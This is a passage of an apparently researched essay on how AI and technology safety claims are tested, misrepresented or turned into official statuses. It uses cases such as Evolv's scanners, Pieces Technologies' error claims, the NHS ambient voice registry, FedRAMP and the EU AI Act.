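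Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, avoided that problem by testing the model before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, recorded the model's scores for 198,494 encounters without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis they had used to train the model, 0.94 under a definition based on federal quality reporting, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

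The mix of patients made an even larger difference. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The overall figure could easily mislead a hospital that wanted the model mainly for its inpatients.

Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan researchers published their results.

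### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from ordinary objects, so that people don't have to empty their pockets. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, Evolv advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states installed them.

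In October 2022, an Evolv scanner at a school in Utica, New York, missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials increased the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. A school might reasonably accept either missed knives or frequent false alarms, but Evolv had advertised that schools could avoid both.

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) tested Evolv's weapons scanner with the company's permission and gave it 2.84 out of 3 in a public report. NCS4 also wrote a private report, which the research firm IPVM obtained through a freedom of information request. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, the scanner scored only 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives in the private report and missed them 42% of the time in 24 walk-throughs.

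With only 24 trials, the true miss rate could be from about 22% to 63%, but even 22% would be inconsistent with a claim to detect all weapons. An average is also of limited use to a school, because IPVM said that the scanner never detected certain types of knife. The scanner did better on guns and detected many types every time, but Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, noted that it detected certain pistols only 92% of the time.

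Emails between Evolv and NCS4 showed that an Evolv employee had used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and a conclusion that the scanner did not detect knives consistently. NCS4 said it had used tracked changes to collect feedback and had not let Evolv edit the report directly. Evolv did not dispute the private findings. It said it told venues about the scanner's limitations and that publishing them would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the list of undetected knives private, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the scanner detects every weapon.

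Evolv promoted the NCS4 report as "third party validation" by a "fully independent" tester. The FTC alleged that Evolv left out that it had helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information and sponsored luncheons at NCS4's conferences, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). If the allegations are true, NCS4 was formally a third party, but Evolv gave its customers a false picture of how independent the test was.

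Evolv also had to correct a claim about testing in Britain, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. A February 2024 press release listed a UK government body, the National Protective Security Authority, among testers that had found the scanner "highly effective". The BBC found that the authority did not do this kind of testing. Evolv then changed the wording to say that a British company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the scanner using the authority's standards. Metrix confirmed that it had tested the scanner but denied validating it, because judging the results was outside its remit.

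The FTC's allegations never went to trial because Evolv settled in late 2024. The settlement order prohibits the company from misrepresenting its products and lets some schools cancel their contracts, but imposes no fine. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company said the agency had challenged its past marketing and not the "core efficacy" of its products. The case was about advertising, but the FTC's complaint also alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools and set off alarms for laptops and water bottles.

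Some customers still think the scanners are worth having. A Utah school district told KSL that they were an "effective deterrent" and that fewer weapons had come onto campus since they arrived (*FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*). Even an unreliable scanner could deter students who believe it works. But schools mostly know only about the weapons they find, so a drop in that number could also mean the scanners are missing some.

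New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *New York City turns to AI-powered scanners* reported that Mayor Eric Adams called them "good technology" at the launch. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police later released a four-sentence summary reporting 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans. False alarms occurred in 4.3% of scans but made up about 91% of all alarms. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that passengers may carry, so some of the 12 may not count as successes.

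The scanners may have found no guns during the pilot because nobody carried one through, or because they missed some. Critics called the pilot a failure, but this result doesn't show that the scanners can't detect guns. The police could have measured the miss rate by sending testers through with weapons, as NCS4 did.

### Pieces Technologies' error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that summarises hospital patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same rate. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative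 AI advertising*, Pieces had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries.

If the advertised rate is per summary, 5.4 million summaries could contain up to 54 severe hallucinations, but there could be many times more if the rate is per sentence. A buyer would need to know which it is, and how Pieces separated severe errors from lesser ones. By the same arithmetic that applied to the clinic's chatbot, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations to support its claim with 95% confidence. Someone would have to compare each output with the patient's record closely enough to notice an error that looks plausible.

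The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated the company and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office concluded that the accuracy claims "were likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. This conclusion is a regulator's judgement and does not establish the real error rate.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its advertised hallucination rate. In a reply quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it objected that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention safety. It added that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations by risk. The distinction between accuracy and safety matters less to a hospital, whose doctors may treat patients based on the company's summaries. If there is no shared definition of a severe hallucination, a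 buyer can't interpret the advertised rate unless the company supplies its own definition.

The settlement requires Pieces to explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them or, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes, to have a third party substantiate them. Pieces must also tell customers about known risks and limitations. The agreement lasts five years. Neither this case nor Evolv's led to a fine, so another developer might conclude that an exaggerated claim would cost it little beyond legal fees and some lost contracts.

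### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's claim that its driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers has fared better. Outsiders can check part of this claim because US rules require the company to report certain crashes to NHTSA, which publishes data from the reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have also compared liability claims per mile, and found far fewer for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, for both injuries and property damage.

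Insurance data is a useful check on a company's own crash figures because other people file the claims and have a financial reason to do so. But Waymo employees co-wrote the analyses with Swiss Re's researchers, so the work is not fully independent. The comparison also requires human drivers who face similar conditions. A low claim rate on the streets where Waymo operates would not show that its cars were equally safe on icy rural roads.

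### Why the failures give no base rate

People chose Epic's first model and Evolv's scanners for scrutiny partly because something had gone wrong or the claims looked too good. A buyer who judges AI safety claims by these products may therefore think false claims are much more common than they are.

Outside tests can overstate how often safety claims are false, because false claims attract more suspicion and are more likely to be tested. Suppose 1,000 products come with safety claims, 100 of which are false, and outsiders test 60 of the false claims but only 45 of the 900 true ones. Then 57% of the tested claims would be false, compared with 10% of all the claims. Publicity can widen the gap further. If journalists report 90% of the failures and 30% of the successes, about 80% of the reported cases will be failures.

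The number of known failures can also understate the true number, because harm from AI is often hard to trace. A stabbing revealed the missed knife in Utica, but many AI errors are much less visible.

Even so, the cases show that a product's popularity is poor evidence that anyone has validated it. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first model, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. A hospital that relied on the others' judgement could have been relying on hospitals that had checked the model no more than it had.

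Researchers can avoid the selection problem by examining every product on an official list. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. Researchers who searched for published clinical validation of these devices found none for a substantial share. This is partly because the agency can clear many devices, often without a new clinical trial, on the grounds that they are substantially equivalent to ones already on the market.

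Those reviews measure how much evidence a hospital can read, not how many devices work. A manufacturer may have given the agency good evidence that it never published. Recalls provide some information about later failures, but a recall may concern a device's hardware rather than its AI, and a little-used device may escape a recall because few people have had the chance to notice its faults.

### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

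Cybersecurity offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison between companies' own assessments and outside ones. US defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must meet 110 security requirements. Many have scored themselves on these, and government assessors have later assessed some of the same companies. Both use the same list, so a difference between their scores is easier to interpret than a dispute about what counts as sepsis or a severe hallucination.

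The comparison still has weaknesses. A contractor's security can change between the two assessments, and a contractor that expects an inspection may fix problems or lower its own score beforehand. If officials mainly inspect contractors that worry them, self-scores will also look less reliable than they are across the industry. The best test would be to choose contractors at random and compare each one's outside score with the last score it reported before it knew it had been chosen.

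The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme was about to make outside assessments much more common. Under the original timetable, described by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), contracts began to require self-assessments in November 2025, and third-party assessments were due to follow on 10 November 2026. The Pentagon expected 35% of contractors to need a third-party assessment at the programme's middle level and only 2% to qualify at that level through self-assessment, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). Officials could then have compared self-scores with outside scores for a large group of companies, whether or not anyone suspected them of exaggerating.

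The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its cybersecurity certification program in July 2026 but kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*). It also began a 60-day review to reduce cost and complexity for smaller contractors, according to Alspach (2026) in *CMMC*. The Pentagon still requires companies to protect the information, so the pause mainly affects who checks whether they do.

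The dispute was still going on in December. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Florida assessment firm had sued the Pentagon, alleging that it bypassed public rulemaking when it imposed the pause. The firm has a financial interest in restoring the requirement, though that doesn't make its legal argument wrong.

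Most respondents to an industry survey covered in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* were still working towards middle-level certification or already had it. Their assessment results could give too favourable a picture of self-scores, because companies that expect to pass have the most reason to volunteer for an assessment.

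## How a claim becomes an official status

A contractor's security score or a seller's error rate becomes harder to recognise as the company's own claim once an institution puts the company's name on an official list. This usually happens in four steps: the company enters its statement on a form, an official checks that the form is complete, the institution publishes the company's name, and buyers read the list.

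Suppose the company selling the medical chatbot tested version 3 on 2,100 questions, had an AI judge grade the answers, and found none that were unsafe. When a form asks whether the company has tested its product for clinical safety, the company ticks "yes" and attaches the report. The tick doesn't show the uncertainty that remains after a perfect result on so few questions. An official then confirms that the file contains a report but doesn't assess it, so the test conditions don't affect the outcome. The published list names the company but omits which version was tested and who graded the answers. A clinic that finds the company on a government web page may reasonably suppose that someone in government checked whether the chatbot was safe.

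Nobody in this example lied or broke a rule. Lists are useful because they are short, but this one left out most of what the clinic would need to judge the claim.

### Why a listing does more than evidence

The philosopher John Searle argued in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that many social facts, including official statuses, have the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper from the right printing works (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). It can buy lunch only because people accept it as money. Searle called such a role a status function, and it brings rights, duties and permissions that the paper's physical properties could not provide.

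In public purchasing, a complete application is enough to get a product listed, and the listing gives a hospital manager something to cite. A good test report might convince the manager that a product is safe, but colleagues who haven't read it may still ask why the hospital chose that product. The manager can answer that it's on the national list, even if nobody in the hospital has opened the report. People can also accept a status without believing much in it, so a manager who privately doubts the list can still use it.

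Searle noted that rules of the form "X counts as Y" can be chained, so that the Y of one rule is the X of the next. A signed form may count as self-certification, self-certification may count as grounds for a listing, and a hospital committee may treat the listing as proof that someone has dealt with safety. The people at each step need to know only about the step before theirs.

If everyone accepts a medical product as "approved", then it is approved, just as acceptance can make a piece of paper into money. But acceptance cannot make the product accurate, so an approved product may still get a patient's diagnosis wrong. Words such as "compliant" make this easy to forget because people use them for both the status and the property it is supposed to indicate.

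### The NHS registry of AI note-taking tools

AI scribes, also called ambient voice technology (AVT), listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes. Doctors in England were using them before anyone had established which products were good. Healthcare Management's *Doctors 'using unapproved AI software' to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes a letter in which NHS England, which leads the health service there, warned that tools it considered non-compliant were "still being widely used in clinical practice". In November 2025, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* counted 118 AI scribes on the market. Only nine were claimed to be registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class, and the reviewers could confirm only six of those on the official register.

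NHS England responded with a national registry, which its chief clinical information officer called a "tactical response" in Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, named in HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026). By 8 October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers. Twelve had joined, and one of the original 19, Optum (EMIS), was no longer listed, with no reason given on the page.

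NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), the notice inviting applications, sets out what a supplier had to file. This is the version that NHS England last edited in February 2026:

| What the supplier files | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Prices and product literature | The supplier |
| A form on how the tool connects to patient-record systems | The supplier |
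| Recorded demonstrations, at most three minutes for each capability | The supplier |
| A statement on accuracy, limits, bias and monitoring | The supplier |
| Evidence of benefit in the NHS | Case studies or reports, which the supplier or someone else may write |
| A completed DTAC, the NHS's standard assessment for digital products | The supplier, with supporting certificates that may come from outside bodies |
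| Registration as a Class I medical device | The supplier declares that it meets the rules, then registers with the regulator |
| Evidence that it monitors safety after sale | The supplier |
| A signed declaration on capability, functionality and performance | An authorised officer of the supplier |

Several items in this self-declaration are themselves self-declared. DTAC covers clinical safety, for example, but under the relevant NHS standard suppliers verify the safety of their own products. British device law requires an approved outside body to certify products only from Class IIa, the class above Class I, so Class I registration is not a regulator's verdict, although it sounds like one. A hospital could provide independent evidence of benefit by running a proper study, but the notice also accepts case studies and sets no minimum sample or maximum error rate.

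NHS England's purchasing hub then reviews the application "for completeness" and tells the supplier about errors or missing documents. The hub's staff also give feedback on the demonstration videos, which goes slightly beyond checking for completeness. However, a supplier can record a demonstration as many times as it likes and submit the one that went well.

The listing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose 95% of suppliers with safe tools and 80% of suppliers with unsafe ones could complete the application. By the earlier arithmetic, a listing would raise a 70% probability that a tool is safe to only about 73%. The documents behind the listing could be much stronger evidence if they include a good test. NHS buyers can see them by contacting the hub, but the public can see only the names.

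The registry may still be an improvement, because hospitals can now find in one place the documents they once had to request from dozens of companies, and a company that can't produce a safety file isn't listed. Whether this helps patients depends on how many buyers read the documents, and nobody appears to have published that number.

### A list that settles nothing, and an instruction to hurry

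NHS England states on the registry page that "all assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation". In *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, it adds that it does not endorse any of the suppliers and makes only "preliminary completion checks".

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives each hospital substantial work to do. The hospital should appoint a clinical safety officer, write its own safety case and hazard log, and assess the risks to patients' data. It should ask what evidence the supplier has about errors and omissions, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It may also be liable if the tool contributes to harm. But the guidance describes the registry as "an accepted list of suppliers", which readers can easily take to mean that NHS England has accepted the suppliers.

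Hospitals also face pressure to move quickly. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* for 2026 to 2029 tells them to deploy the technology "at pace, with due regard to the national AVT registry". NHS England's *Next steps on planning and priorities for 2026/27* (2026) again lists wider deployment among the year's productivity improvements.

A manager who receives both messages has to buy soon, consult the list, and remember that being listed does not establish that a product is safe. The easiest way to reconcile these demands is to choose a listed supplier and treat the listing as most of the safety check. Conscientious managers can avoid this by doing the local safety work, and the registry saves them time without reducing safety. But it is easier to audit whether a hospital met a deadline than whether its hazard log is any good, so a busy hospital is more likely to skimp on the log.

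Other organisations soon described the registry in stronger terms than NHS England's disclaimer supports. PharmiWeb's *Healthcare leaders welcome new national registry for AI note taking tools* (2026) quotes a director of the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations, welcoming tools that leaders "can be sure comply with clinical safety and data standards". Even a critic of light regulation, in the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, used the phrase "NHS-approved AVT self-certified supplier registry", which puts "NHS-approved" before "self-certified".

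Suppliers had a commercial reason to go further, and some did. Epro announced that the registry "ensures suppliers and solutions meet the NHS standards". X-on Health's *AVT registry means safer AI in primary care* correctly described the listed products as having "self-declared" their compliance, but one paragraph later called the registry a step towards a system in which "only clinically validated" tools can operate. X-on also mentioned outside safety audits of its product, so the tool may well have better support than the listing alone provides. T-Pro (2026) more carefully wrote that listed technologies had "formally self-certified".

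Buyers can legally use suppliers that aren't on NHS England's supplier registry, and a supplier's absence from it can mislead them too. Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England's supplier registry* (2026) reported that a Buckinghamshire hospital trust had signed with System C, an unlisted supplier. System C couldn't yet join because it needed a live customer to supply evidence of benefit, so its absence wasn't a sign of danger.

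### The same status on different terms

On 29 July 2026, the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in Britain, published guidance stating that tools that only transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review are not medical devices. On the same day, NHS England updated its notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. The new version no longer lists registration as a Class I medical device among the things a supplier must demonstrate, although its opening description still calls for it.

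The requirement for being listed (Searle's X) changed, but the status of being listed (his Y) stayed the same. A supplier listed in January had to show a registration that one listed in October may not have needed, and both appear on the same alphabetical list. The loss may be small, because Class I registration never involved an outside check of the product. But registration brought legal duties to monitor the product and report serious incidents to the regulator, and a buyer can no longer infer from a listing that a supplier has these duties.

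Patients have found errors in AI-written notes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that one patient's test result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told the damage was there. Another scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

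These cases don't show whether the registry is failing, because the reports don't identify the products. The errors could have come from listed tools, unlisted ones or both. Healthwatch, the patient watchdog that collected such accounts, also points out in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do. One patient told Healthwatch that a letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

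Better evidence may come from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), an independent patient safety investigator. It began investigating AI scribes in hospitals on 6 August 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS*. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating while the safety implications "are not fully understood", and that hospitals may lack mature ways to report AI incidents. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027, when buyers will have been using the registry to guide purchases for about a year and a half.

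### When the law tells buyers to rely on a status

NHS England lets hospitals ignore its list. US law gives more force to an authorisation from FedRAMP, the programme that reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. In the traditional process, a provider pays an accredited assessor to examine its security and submits the results for government review. Under the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, other agencies must then presume the assessment is adequate when deciding whether to use the service.

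The presumption applies to the evidence, and an agency official still has to authorise the service and accept the risk. An agency head can also require more security by finding a "demonstrable need" for it. But under the presumption, officials need a reason to ask for more evidence, whereas they might otherwise have to justify approving a service on thin evidence.

Congress had a good argument for this. Agencies used to spend months repeating one another's reviews of the same service, and a small agency may be much worse at reviewing than a specialist team. If a shared review finds a serious flaw 80% of the time and a rushed review by one agency finds it 50% of the time, any single agency choosing between the two would be safer relying on the shared review.

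Agencies that rely on a central review also share its mistakes. In this example, the central review misses the flaw 20% of the time, which leaves every agency that relies on it exposed. If four agencies each did a rushed review and shared their findings, all four would miss the flaw only about 6% of the time, provided their errors were independent. In practice, the advantage would be smaller because they would read many of the same documents and miss some of the same things. Still, a presumption is safer when agencies that happen to look again can easily report a problem to the rest.

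A legal presumption is also only as reliable as the review behind it. An agency that sees only the word "authorised" can't tell whether the reviewers were confident or had serious doubts. To find out, it would have to read the review file, which the presumption excuses it from re-examining.

### Companies that confer the status themselves

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets many companies award the official mark to their own AI systems. The Act classes systems as high-risk if they are intended for certain uses in areas such as hiring, education and access to public benefits. The provider, usually the developer, must then meet requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and carry out a conformity assessment before sale.

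For most of the listed areas, the assessment is "internal control", which involves no outside body. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. EU governments are not supposed to create unjustified obstacles for a system that complies and carries the mark.

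Some systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Providers of biometric systems need one if they haven't fully applied the relevant official standards. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require one. When a notified body takes part in the assessment, its identification number follows the CE marking. A buyer who doesn't know to look for the number would have trouble telling an outside assessment from a company's own.

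The declaration carries legal risk, because a provider that breaches its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies face the lower of the two. Authorities can also demand the technical documentation. As with American cars, the arrangement depends on whether anyone checks and whether there is a clear standard to check against.

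Delays to the AI standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the rules. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's Parliament and Council agreed to move them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

A provider can also avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that its system poses no significant risk, even though its use appears on the list. This exemption is for limited functions, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, and a system that profiles people can't qualify. The provider must register the system, record its reasoning and show that reasoning to the authorities on request. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to drop the registration requirement, but the negotiators kept it. Without registration, an authority would often not know that there was any reasoning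 to request.

Under British device law, too, which rules apply can depend on how a company describes its product. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives the example of two companies whose scribes work identically. The scribe sold as a tool for summarising consultations is not a medical device, but the one advertised as a tool that "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is. The Royal College of Physicians objects that regulation should follow what a tool does in practice. A summary that leaves out a symptom can affect a diagnosis however the company markets the tool.

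The MHRA's approach is defensible because a regulator can't foresee every use of a general tool, and holding companies to their own advertising discourages exaggerated claims. Under the guidance, a company also can't use a disclaimer to escape regulation if it adds a feature that suggests diagnoses. Even so, the rule rewards a company for promising less without requiring it to build anything safer. A hospital can therefore infer very little about a scribe's error rate from its legal status as "not a medical device".

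### Regulatory licences

Once a status gives companies access to a market, they will want it whether or not it gives buyers any information. The law professor Frank Partnoy made this argument about credit ratings in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). From the 1930s, American regulators wrote ratings into their rules, for instance by restricting banks to bonds with good ratings. A company that wanted to sell bonds to banks then needed a good rating even if the banks already knew everything the rating agency knew.

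Partnoy called such a rating a regulatory licence. In his account, the agency mainly sells access to a legal benefit, though it appears to sell information. He pointed out that agencies often downgraded a borrower only after market prices had fallen, and that they prospered anyway. Customers who wanted information would leave a reviewer that was late or wrong, but an agency that sells a licence can survive poor judgement as long as the rules require its ratings.

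The main objection is that ratings also give investors information. Agencies had customers before regulators relied on ratings, and *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) suggests that investors still learned from them decades later. In 1982, Moody's split its broad grades into finer ones without any change in the borrowers themselves, and bond prices moved in the direction of the new grades. The value of a licence can't easily explain this movement, because regulations mostly depended on the broad grades.

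Kisgen and Strahan also found evidence for the licence in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010). They studied a Canadian agency whose ratings began to count under American rules in 2003. Afterwards, companies with better ratings from this agency than from its rivals could borrow more cheaply, by about 0.39 percentage points for each step on the rating scale. Investors already had the agency's ratings before the change, which gave those ratings a new legal effect.

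Ratings therefore seem to have worked both as information and as licences, and an official status for an AI system can do the same. FedRAMP authorisation is a strong licence because federal agencies generally need it for the cloud services they use, and it also reflects a real security review. The NHS registry is a weaker licence because hospitals may buy from suppliers outside it, and it also conveys less information. Under internal control, a provider grants itself the licence of a CE marking and is subject to penalties if it was not entitled to do so.

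One way to estimate how much of a status's value comes from the permission it grants is to see who still seeks it when it is no longer required. The defence contractors who kept pursuing certification during the Pentagon's pause may have found it useful for other reasons, or they may have expected the requirement to return.

### Assurances that travel beyond their scope

A status based on a thorough independent check can still mislead buyers who apply it to something the check didn't cover. One example is FedRAMP's AI fast track, which began giving priority in August 2025 to chatbots for everyday use by federal workers. The criteria in FedRAMP (2025) include single sign-on, control over who can use which features, separation of customers' data, and the ability to meet the programme's security requirements within two months. A company also had to show demand from at least five large agencies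 or get a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list.

None of these criteria covers whether the chatbot's answers are accurate or biased. That isn't a fault in a security programme, and a chatbot that leaked government data would be a serious problem however good its answers were. But an agency would be wrong to treat "authorised" as enough reason to let staff summarise disability claims with the chatbot, without testing how often it leaves out a medical condition. Other federal rules require agencies to test AI before high-impact uses, but an official who doesn't recognise a use as high-impact could easily assume the authorisation covered it.

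The launch of the NHS registry similarly generalized from one product to many. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced the 19 suppliers and cited a London study of more than 17,000 patient encounters. Clinicians using an AI scribe spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. The study tested one tool, which Digital Health identifies as TORTUS. The results are decent evidence for that tool but little evidence about the other 18 suppliers' products, which may be slower or make more mistakes.

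The same announcement promised that the technology would "accurately generate" transcripts and summaries, but the results it quoted were about time and the number of patients seen. Those results don't show whether the output was accurate, since a scribe could save a doctor three minutes and still omit the word "null".

Version changes are harder to notice because the product keeps its name. The NHS registry mostly lists companies and relies on them to keep their documents current. A supplier could replace the language model behind its scribe and remain on the list with a safety file about the old model. New features can matter even more. A scribe that at first only summarises consultations may become a medical device under the MHRA's guidance if it later suggests treatments, while the hospital's records still describe the tool it bought. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology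 products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, advises hospitals to secure contract rights to address new risks, including when the AI model changes.

An assurance also may not hold for a different group of patients. NHS England warns that scribes may do worse with some accents, with people who speak English as a second language, and with speech disorders. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the AI-generated notes didn't match what they had meant to say. Suppliers must file evidence of benefit for the care setting they propose, but the public list doesn't show the setting. The October list includes a company called Dentistry Dashboard alongside suppliers to large hospitals and doesn't distinguish between them.

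Small differences in scope can use up much of what a good test provides. Suppose a test has raised the probability that a tool is safe from 70% to 92%, but for an earlier version, at another hospital, with a different mix of patients. If each of those three differences has an 80% chance of not mattering, independently of the others, the chance that the test still applies is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. When it doesn't apply, the buyer is back at 70%:

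$$0.51 \times 0.92 + 0.49 \times 0.70 \approx 0.81$$

The test adds only half as much confidence in the buyer's setting as it did where the tool was tested, even though the test was sound and the seller reported it honestly. If the buyer needs to be 90% sure, the tool meets that requirement where it was tested but not where the buyer will use it.

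## How permission arises without a decision

The buyer in the last calculation compares its confidence in the tool with a threshold before using it. An institution can also start using a system without anyone making that comparison. Staff get access during a trial, a review drags on, another department's approval seems good enough, and after a few years everyone treats the system as permitted. This is de facto permission, in which people use a system as if someone had authorised it, although nobody with authority decided, on adequate evidence, to allow it.

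### Conditions, accepted risks and tolerance

De facto permission can look like three other arrangements. In a conditional authorisation, an official allows a use on stated terms, such as a deadline for fixing a fault. In a recorded risk acceptance, a named official writes down the known and unknown risks and decides to proceed anyway. Tolerance means the people in charge know about an unauthorised use and choose not to stop it. For example, a hospital manager may know that doctors dictate notes to an unapproved app and say nothing.

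| Arrangement | Who decided | What the record contains | What would end the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional authorisation | An official with authority | Permission and its terms | A broken condition or an expiry date |
| Recorded risk acceptance | A named official | The risks, the gaps in the evidence and the reasons for proceeding | The official changing their mind |
| Tolerance | Nobody, though someone in charge knows | Usually nothing | Someone enforcing the rules |
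| De facto permission | Nobody, on adequate evidence | Often a contract, a listing or another agency's approval | Unclear, because nobody has the job |

Under tolerance, the doctors and the manager both know that nobody approved the app, whereas under de facto permission people usually assume that somebody did. Tolerance can turn into de facto permission when staff change. A new doctor who sees every colleague using the app will probably assume that the hospital checked it.

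"Adequate evidence" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. A signature doesn't rule out de facto permission, because an official may sign a form based on a brochure. An official can accept a risk without complete evidence about the system, but needs an accurate account of what evidence is missing.

### Two agencies with the same evidence

Suppose two benefits agencies use the same AI system to summarise disability claims. Each has only the seller's test report, so neither knows how often the system leaves out a medical condition. At the first agency, an official describes this gap in a signed memo, accepts the risk for a year and states what finding would make her stop using the system. At the second, staff start using the system when it arrives with a software upgrade.

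On the first day, claimants at both agencies face the same risk, because a signature doesn't make a summary more accurate. The agencies differ in how they respond when something goes wrong. Suppose one such system in ten has a serious fault that does one unit of harm a month and is discovered in the third month. If the official at the first agency hears about the fault and stops the system after four months, the expected harm is 0.4 units. If nobody at the second agency is responsible for stopping the system and staff keep using it for the full year, the expected harm is 1.2 units.

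The memo also lets a third agency learn that nobody has measured the omissions. If that agency hears only that the second one uses the system, it may wrongly infer that someone there checked.

A sceptic could reply that busy officials sign whatever their staff give them. If this official would have signed regardless of the evidence, the first agency also has only de facto permission, though it is better documented. The memo might even do harm by reassuring staff who would otherwise have read the summaries carefully. One way to find out is to ask the official what test result would have led her to refuse, because if she can't name one, she probably didn't make a decision.

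### Microsoft's GCC High

The best-documented example concerns ordinary cloud software: Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of email, chat and office services for sensitive US government data. FedRAMP, the programme that reviewed GCC High, also reviews AI services. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete FedRAMP's new, faster process at roughly the old "moderate" security level.

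The investigative news organisation ProPublica reconstructed the GCC High review from internal memos, logs, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. In early 2020, Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department's deputy chief information officer, authorised GCC High for her department after an outside assessor and the department's own staff had evaluated it. Her decision also put GCC High on FedRAMP's public marketplace as "in process", and the rules let other agencies deploy it while FedRAMP did its own review.

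That review started in April 2020. FedRAMP asked for diagrams showing how data travels between servers and how Microsoft encrypts it on the way. Microsoft said doing this for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper that explained its encryption strategy but didn't show where along the route it encrypts and decrypts the data. FedRAMP then supplied a template but still didn't get the detail it wanted. Former team members said Amazon and Google routinely provided that level of detail.

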